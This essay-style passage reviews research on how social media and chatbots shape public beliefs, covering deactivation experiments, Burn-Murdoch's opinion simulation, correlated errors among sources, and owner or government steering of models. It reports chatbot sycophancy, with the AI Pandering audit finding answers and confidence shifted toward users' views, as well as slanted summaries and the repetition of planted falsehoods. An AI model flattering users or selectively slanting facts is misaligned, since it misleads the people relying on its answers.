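Felton (2026) explains in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* why an experiment that pays one person to leave Facebook can't show what would have happened if Facebook had never existed. The paper is about teenagers' mental health, but Felton suggests that the same problem affects research on mass exposure to misinformation.

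Leaving Facebook may not undo the effects of joining it. A person who learned from Facebook in 2016 to distrust newspapers might still distrust them after five weeks away in 2020. Allcott and colleagues partly avoided this problem by asking about stories that circulated during the experiment, which people could not have learned years before. Their results are therefore better evidence about belief in new claims than about habits of mind that took years to form.

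The length of the break also matters. A few weeks may be too short for people to replace the news they got from Facebook. Someone who left for three years might subscribe to a newspaper and know more than before, or might lose touch with politics altogether.

Felton considers scale probably the most important difference. When one person leaves, nearly everyone around them stays. The person who left can still hear a rumour from a cousin who saw it on Facebook, or from a television programme that covers whatever is popular online. The comparison group hears the same things, so this indirect effect cancels out when researchers compare the two.

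A simplified calculation shows how much an experiment could miss. Let *d* be the direct effect of using a platform on the share of false claims a person believes, and let *s* be the share of people who use it. Let *g* be the indirect effect that everyone, including non-users, would experience if the whole population used it, and suppose it grows in proportion to *s*. The average effect on society is then

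change in false belief = sd + sg = s(d + g)

An experiment on individuals measures only *d*. Suppose, using invented numbers, *d* is 1 percentage point, *g* is 5 points and 70% of people use the platform. The experiment would find an effect of 1 point, but the platform would have raised false belief in the society by 4.2 points.

The indirect effect could also be negative. Journalists might see and debunk rumours online that they would never have heard if people had only passed them on in person. If *g* were −2, the platform would reduce false belief by 0.7 points overall, even though it misled its own users. Small effects in short experiments are therefore compatible with either serious harm to society or no harm.

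Felton recommends experiments that assign whole groups, such as schools, so that friends leave or join a platform together. These would capture rumours that pass between friends, but not changes in national television or in how politicians campaign. Studies of places that gained a platform at different times, like the research on Craigslist, could capture more of these changes. CSMaP's *Deactivation Experiment* describes plans for a trial in many countries that will measure news knowledge, but a larger sample will not by itself solve the problem of scale.

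Felton thinks experiments on whole groups could also help measure the effects of widespread access to generative AI. The trials that compare chatbots with search engines randomly assign individuals, so they can't measure what happens when a person's friends, teachers and local reporters all consult chatbots too. If a chatbot gives all of them the same wrong answer, someone who avoids chatbots may still come to believe it.

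## Whether chatbots concentrate influence over beliefs again

In the 1960s, three television networks decided what news most Americans heard each evening. Cable, the web and social media ended that arrangement. In early 2026, several writers argued that chatbots will partly restore it, because a few models now answer questions for hundreds of millions of people and tend to give similar answers. If they are right, the accuracy of public beliefs will depend heavily on the accuracy of those models.

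### The argument that chatbots favour expert opinion

The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, asks whether a technology brings people's views of reality closer together or pushes them apart. Network television brought them closer together, while the printing press pushed them apart by helping Protestants spread their ideas and letting scholars compare texts that contradicted each other. Matthews compares social media to the printing press and chatbots to television.

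Dan Williams, the philosopher who thinks platforms mostly reveal existing views, made a related argument in March. He calls chatbots a "technocratising force" that shifts influence "back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the *Financial Times*, tested the idea with a simulation later that month. Eric Levitz's Vox essay brings together the arguments and the main objections.

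Chatbots could concentrate influence over beliefs because the leading models are few and similar. Training one costs so much that few companies can compete. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* adds that these companies hire from the same pool of a few thousand researchers and train their models on much of the same text, in which newspapers, academic journals and Wikipedia are heavily over-represented. Later training teaches the models to follow mainstream expert opinion.

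Matthews's main example is a dispute on X, Elon Musk's social network. In January 2026, an immigration agent shot and killed a driver, Renee Good, in Minneapolis. Musk claimed that she had tried to run people over. Users asked Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company, and its answers contradicted his claim. Matthews reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave similar answers.

Another premise is that AI companies make money by being useful. A social media company can earn as much from a flat-Earth video as from an astronomy lecture, or more if the flat-Earth video attracts more viewers. But a law firm won't keep paying for a model that invents court cases. Williams adds that companies risk lawsuits and damage to their reputations if their models produce dangerous falsehoods.

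This is a good reason to expect accurate answers about contracts and computer code, but a weaker reason to expect them about politics. People in the sycophancy experiments preferred chatbots that agreed with them, and a company with few business customers could decide to offer a chatbot that flatters its users. Levitz thinks it is hard to make a model biased in private conversations without also making it worse at work tasks. That may be true of crude changes, but a chatbot could present political facts selectively and still summarise a contract well.

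The last premise is that people will accept what chatbots tell them. Levitz and Williams argue that a chatbot can patiently answer each person's doubts, and that admitting a mistake to one in private is less embarrassing than losing an argument to a person in public. But in the experiments on conspiracy theories, chatbots promoted false theories about as well as they debunked them, so their patience helps spread expert views only when they argue for those views.

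Hvylya's *Philosopher Explained How LLMs Could Undo the Damage of a Decade* reports that Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative". He says his strongest reason for believing it is his own extensive use of chatbots and how their answers compare with other sources. Because he writes about philosophy for a living, he probably asks chatbots more careful questions than most people do.

### Burn-Murdoch's simulation

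Burn-Murdoch's analysis is the most direct attempt to test whether chatbots moderate political opinion. Hvylya's *Grok Nudges Right, GPT Nudges Left* describes the method. He took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans' political views, and had each chatbot discuss each topic several times with simulated users. Language models played these users, half with no political background and half with a persona based on the beliefs of real Americans. He matched simulated users with chatbots using YouGov polling on which chatbots each party's supporters prefer.

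He found that Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right, while ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek steered them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. On average, all four drew users with extreme views towards the middle, even when the chatbot had information about the user's politics.

The simulation did not measure how far people would move. James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist, explains in UnHerd (2026) that Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final opinion as a weighted average:

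final position = 0.8 × user's starting position + 0.2 × chatbot's position

Suppose a chatbot always answers at 4 on an invented scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right), and each user moves a fifth of the way toward that position. A user who starts at 1 ends at 1.6, and one who starts at 9 ends at 8, so the gap between them shrinks from 8 points to 6.4. The gap would shrink by a fifth wherever the chatbot stood, as long as both users heard the same position. Under this formula, opinions therefore always converge unless the chatbot adapts to its user.

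Burn-Murdoch took the 20% weight from research on persuasion. Rosen-Birch says that research does not support the weight, because the chatbots in the studies had instructions to persuade people and the participants had agreed to a conversation. He also doubts that one language model's response to another shows how a person would respond.

The useful result is about the chatbots, not the users. Let *m* be the chatbot's position with a neutral user, *u* the user's starting position, and *k* how far the chatbot moves towards the user, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (complete agreement). The chatbot's position is then *m* + *k*(*u* − *m*). Putting this into Burn-Murdoch's formula gives

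reduction in the user's distance from *m* = 20% × (1 − k)

A chatbot that shifted its position halfway towards each user's would still bring opinions together, but only half as fast. One that agreed completely with each user would have no effect. A chatbot would push people apart only if it took more extreme positions than its users.

This helps explain why another audit seems to contradict Burn-Murdoch's. *AI Pandering* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok on immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. It also used simulated users, who had political personas but never stated their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different personas and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. A chatbot can do all this and still end up more moderate than the user, so the two results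 are compatible if *k* is between 0 and 1.

But they affect accuracy differently. If a chatbot becomes less confident about vaccine safety because the user seems sceptical, its answer is worse than the one a neutral user would get, even if it is still better than what the sceptic believed before. The audit found that chatbots adapted their answers most to extreme personas, and people with such views may have the most to learn from an unaltered answer.

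Moderate opinions aren't necessarily accurate. The centre of American politics is a poor guide to the effects of a tariff, and the political centre differs between countries. From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a critical blog post, also questions Burn-Murdoch's scale. A large share of Americans appeared to be at the far-left end of the scale, and after an exchange with Burn-Murdoch the blogger concluded that this position was roughly Barack Obama's. If so, some of the "extreme" users whose views the chatbots moderated were ordinary Democrats.

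Another part of Burn-Murdoch's analysis is more relevant to accuracy. He found that people who post on social media are more likely than the general population to believe claims such as a link between vaccines and autism, while chatbots almost never agreed with them.

### Broadcasting, the web, social media and chatbots compared

Chatbots resemble broadcasting in some ways and social media in others.

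| | Network television, 1960s | The web | Social media | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can publish | A few broadcasters | Anyone with a website, though search engines affect who finds it | Anyone with an account | A few companies' models write the answers, using text by millions of people |
| What brings success | The largest possible audience | High search rankings, advertising, subscriptions | Clicks, comments and shares | Usefulness to paying customers, and users' approval |
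| Whether people see the same thing | Mostly | Only if they open the same pages | No, each person has a different feed | Roughly, for short neutral questions; less so when the chatbot adapts to the user |
| How people correct errors | Rival reporters and on-air corrections | Other websites and, on Wikipedia, other editors | Replies and fact-checks, often after a post has spread | Follow-up questions, better pages to search, or a new version of the model |
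| Who can interfere | Owners, advertisers, regulators and official sources | Search companies, governments and people who manipulate rankings | Platform owners, governments and networks of fake accounts | Model owners, governments and people who plant text for the models to find |

Grouping media this way simplifies their history. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), Burn-Murdoch describes the printing press as democratising and radio as a monopoly for elites. From Arse to Elbow replies that early presses were expensive and soon came under state control, while radio had amateur broadcasters from the 1920s. The Argument notes that printing also helped governments centralise records and turned London's English into a national standard. So a technology can spread both dissent and uniformity, and which effect is stronger may depend on who owns the technology and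 what the law allows.

The same applies to chatbots. They can produce an argument for almost any position on request, so what people read could become more varied even if only four or five companies control the models. The Argument gives more weight to control over production. But the accuracy of people's beliefs depends on which answers they get when they don't ask for a particular side.

Chatbots' errors may be the hardest to correct. When a newspaper prints a false figure, rivals and readers can all see it. A chatbot answers in private, so nobody else knows that the answer was wrong, and the company can't notify everyone who read it. Audits provide the closest thing to a public record of these errors.

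On Wikipedia, a one-sided claim has to survive challenges from editors who disagree, but only Grok can edit Grokipedia, the encyclopedia it writes. A writer for Prospect found that Grokipedia had invented a subtitle for one of the writer's own books. The writer could suggest a correction and cite a source, but Grok had to check the suggestion and make the change.

### Chatbots as a summary of what people have written

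In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi give a different account of why chatbots matter to society. They compare chatbots with markets, bureaucracies and democracy, and reject the idea that a chatbot is a mind with its own goals. All of these reduce a complicated world to something people can use. The price of wheat, for instance, compresses everything that affects its supply into one number, so a baker doesn't need to know about the weather in Ukraine. A census similarly summarizes a population.

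On one view, a language model is a summary of an enormous body of text. Someone who asks it a question is dealing indirectly with the people who wrote that text, although it seems like talking to a machine. Summaries always leave things out, and those who decide what to leave out gain power over others.

On this account, how well a model's answer reflects expert opinion may depend on the topic. Its answer about climate change draws on a large scientific literature, so it will probably reflect what climate scientists think. Its answer about how to appeal a school's decision in a small town may be a blend of advice written for other places. Farrell and Shalizi explain that training a statistical model for good average performance means accepting worse performance in rare situations, and that the model may give no sign that a situation is rare.

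Full Fact found errors of this kind when chatbots described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A person in Northern Ireland might repeatedly get English rules, while someone in England would see nothing wrong. Chatbots could therefore be accurate on average and still keep misleading the same minority.

Farrell and Shalizi also point out that companies update their largest models only at long intervals because training is expensive. The systems that rank social media posts cost less and can change much faster. Web search lets a chatbot find newer facts between updates, but it doesn't change how the model interprets them.

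### When everyone makes the same mistake

Average accuracy can't show whether people make the same mistakes or different ones. Suppose a society gets its facts from five independent sources, each with a fifth of the public. Each source is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions, and everyone believes the source they use. The chance that at least three of the five are wrong is

10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.058

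Now suppose everyone switches to a single source that is wrong only 10% of the time. The table compares the two societies.

| | Five independent sources | One shared source |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of people who are wrong | 20% | 10% |
| Questions on which most people are wrong | 6% | 10% |
| Questions on which everyone is wrong | 0.03% | 10% |
| Questions on which nobody is wrong | 33% | 90% |

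The typical person makes half as many mistakes with the shared source. But a majority vote would be wrong more often, on 10% of questions instead of 6%. And when the shared source is wrong, nobody believes the right answer, so nobody is likely to point out the mistake. With five sources, everyone is wrong on about one question in 3,000.

The better-informed society may still make worse decisions, depending on the question. The shared source is clearly better when each person is deciding which medicine to take. For a vote on going to war, the five sources may be better, provided that people on the wrong side accept the result or listen to the others.

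The example also assumes that the five sources make their mistakes independently, which real news organisations often don't. When the networks all reported the second attack in the Gulf of Tonkin, they were repeating the same officials. Suppose the five sources copy one report on a share *c* of questions, and that the report is also wrong 20% of the time. The majority is then wrong on

0.2c + 0.058(1 − c)

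of questions. This exceeds 10% once *c* is above about 0.3. So if the five sources merely repeat each other on more than three questions in ten, the single source produces a better-informed majority too. Replacing five newspapers that print the same agency story would cost little diversity, while replacing five with reporters of their own would cost a lot.

### Whether different chatbots make the same mistakes

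Using several chatbots would restore some independence if they made different mistakes. If two chatbots are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1% of questions. If their errors are identical, both will be wrong on 10%, and asking the second will only make the user more confident.

Vox describes a study of more than 1.6 million fact-check requests that X users sent to Grok or Perplexity in 2025. The two chatbots' ratings agreed in most cases and strongly disagreed in only a small fraction. On X, Grok's ratings matched those of professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers' ratings matched each other 64% of the time. Grok did about as well as the fact-checkers when the researchers used it through its developer interface.

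Agreement between two chatbots is encouraging if both are right, but much less so if they share an error. Overall agreement rates don't distinguish these cases, so researchers have to look at questions where at least one chatbot is wrong and count how often the other gives the same wrong answer.

Three of the four assistants in the broadcasters' test named Francis as the current pope after his death, so someone who checked one assistant's answer with another could easily have got the same mistake again. Assistants are likely to share this kind of error because their models all learned from text written while Francis was alive.

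Chatbots differed more in how often they repeated planted falsehoods. In NewsGuard's audit of pro-China claims, DeepSeek repeated falsehoods in 40% of its responses and ChatGPT in 13%, to the same set of questions. Even if DeepSeek also failed everywhere ChatGPT did, ChatGPT avoided the falsehood in at least two-thirds of the cases where DeepSeek repeated it. Checking with ChatGPT would therefore have helped many DeepSeek users, although few people are likely to do so.

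The Argument suggests that when chatbots are wrong, they tend to err towards the mainstream view. Their refusal to endorse well-known conspiracy theories fits this pattern, but their repetition of Chinese state media claims about Taiwan does not. Errors towards the mainstream should do less damage on average than wild inventions. But they are more likely to be shared, and harder for a reader to notice, because other respectable sources contain the same mistake.

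### Whether expert opinion deserves more influence

If chatbots strengthen expert opinion, people's beliefs become more accurate only where the experts are right. According to Hvylya's *LLMs as New Intelligence Bureaus*, Williams accepts that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that chatbots could reduce the variety of views. He compares chatbots with the bureaus of experts that the American journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago to supply reliable information. He says Lippmann put too much faith in experts' willingness to serve the public.

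In the network era, the consensus could exclude people who later seemed right. Matthews recalls that in 1961 CBS fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation in the South. A few years later, Smith could have said the same things without trouble. *From Arse to Elbow* argues that some of today's fringe opinions may turn out to be right, and that chatbots are bound to be wrong about many things because expert opinion is wrong or incomplete.

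Williams replies that chatbots should be compared with the sources people actually use, most of which are less reliable. This is convincing for individual users. Someone who believes the experts on every medical question will make some mistakes, but fewer than someone who believes a popular video. The comparison doesn't fully resolve the worry about society, because experts need critics to discover their errors. Critics could still publish in journals and on the web, where a chatbot can find their work, but they may struggle to win an audience if most people read only the chatbot's summary.

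In *Power to the laypeople!* (2026), the economist Lionel Page expects chatbots to reduce experts' power. He argues that experts have "intellectual market power" when their audience can't easily check their claims or compare them with other views, much as a shop can overcharge customers who can't compare prices.

Page's example is the French scientist Didier Raoult, who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19 and often answered critics by citing his status. Raoult's first study did not assign treatment at random, and its final analysis left out several treated patients who had done badly. His second study had 80 treated patients and no control group. Few members of the public could have worked this out from the papers in 2020. Now anyone can ask a chatbot, and Page got a clear answer in plain English when he asked ChatGPT a neutral question about the drug.

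Page and Williams are mostly describing different things, so they disagree less than they seem to. Raoult was one expert who disagreed with the evidence his field eventually accepted. A chatbot that summarises a whole field makes it harder for such an expert to rely on status, and gives the field's collective judgement more influence. Both changes should make beliefs more accurate when the field is right.

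The example is also easier than the situation people faced at the time. By 2026, researchers had tested hydroxychloroquine thoroughly and written a great deal about the results. In March 2020, a chatbot could have pointed out the weaknesses in Raoult's studies, but it couldn't have determined whether the drug worked. Laypeople can also use chatbots to challenge experts who are right. A user who asks for flaws in a sound vaccine study will probably get a list of real limitations, and may not realise that most good studies have some.

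### Owners and governments

When many people rely on the same few sources, the owners of those sources have a great deal of influence. Roper objects that people may exchange media owners for AI companies that have even less interest in holding the powerful to account. Williams's argument depends on commercial pressure keeping what these companies' chatbots say close to the evidence.

Supporters of this view point to the antisemitic posts Grok produced after xAI changed its instructions in 2025. The company had to reverse many of the changes. In *The Road to MechaHitler*, Krugman argues that models usually summarise informed opinion fairly well, so deliberately pushing one away from it can have results its owner didn't want.

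Grok seems to have moved in the direction its owner wanted, and people still use it, so one clumsy failure doesn't show that owners can't steer their models. The Argument cites a *New York Times* analysis that found Grok had moved right on government and the economy, though it also cites one in which Grok 4 still leaned slightly further left than Claude. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots and found that Grok was the only mainstream one to have changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. Burn-Murdoch also placed Grok to the right of its rivals.

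Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* predicts that companies will learn from Grok's conspicuous failures, which made people suspicious, and intervene in ways that are harder to detect. GPT-4o's accurate but slanted historical summaries show how this could work. An owner who wanted to protect a favoured industry could have the model mention jobs first and health studies last, without saying anything false about pollution.

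Governments can also pressure the companies. In 2025, the White House warned in an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" that ideological bias in models can make their output less accurate. This concern is reasonable, but it leaves open who decides what counts as bias. A government that buys a lot of AI could cite the same concern to demand answers that suit it. In Levitz's worst case, an authoritarian government makes every major model support its version of events. Governments already have some influence without giving orders, because the models learn from state media.

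Competition offers some protection because people can compare one company's slanted model with others, as they did when Grok contradicted Musk. This works best when the models have different owners in different countries and outsiders audit them regularly, and less well when all the companies are subject to the same government or rely on the same text.

### Whether people will keep getting the same answers

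Competition among chatbots could also split the public again. Skeptical Science's *Consensus machines* describes a good outcome, in which people share a reasonably objective source, and a bad one, in which they choose models trained to confirm what they already think. Some conservative social media sites now have their own chatbots, although Brookings found that they performed unevenly.

People may divide by party over which chatbots they use and believe, even if the chatbots give the same correct answers. In the study of fact-checks on X, users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite was true of Perplexity. People's reactions to a fact-check also depended on their party when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

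Personalisation could divide people further. Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show* warns of assistants that learn each user's values and tastes and repackage the web to match, leaving everyone in their own bubble. Matthews says sycophancy concerns him most. He suspects that serious cases affect a minority of users after very long conversations, and that the threat of large legal payments is pushing companies to fix the problem, but admits he doesn't know. The *AI Pandering* audit suggests that milder sycophancy is common and appears quickly.

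The reach of these effects depends on how people encounter politics. Levitz notes that chatbots could help those who ask questions while other people passively absorb propaganda that AI has made cheaper to produce. So far, there is little sign of the second effect on a large scale. Kotran cites a report in which Harvard's Ash Center said that, as of late October, it knew of no prominent case of deepfakes significantly misleading a group of voters in the 2026 US midterms, although campaigns had spent at least $137 million on AI-generated advertisements.

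*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits, because most people follow little political news and their opinions are hard to change for long. If so, both the hopes and the fears about AI's effect on politics are exaggerated. A person who never wonders whether a claim about crime is true won't ask a chatbot about it, even if the chatbot would answer accurately.
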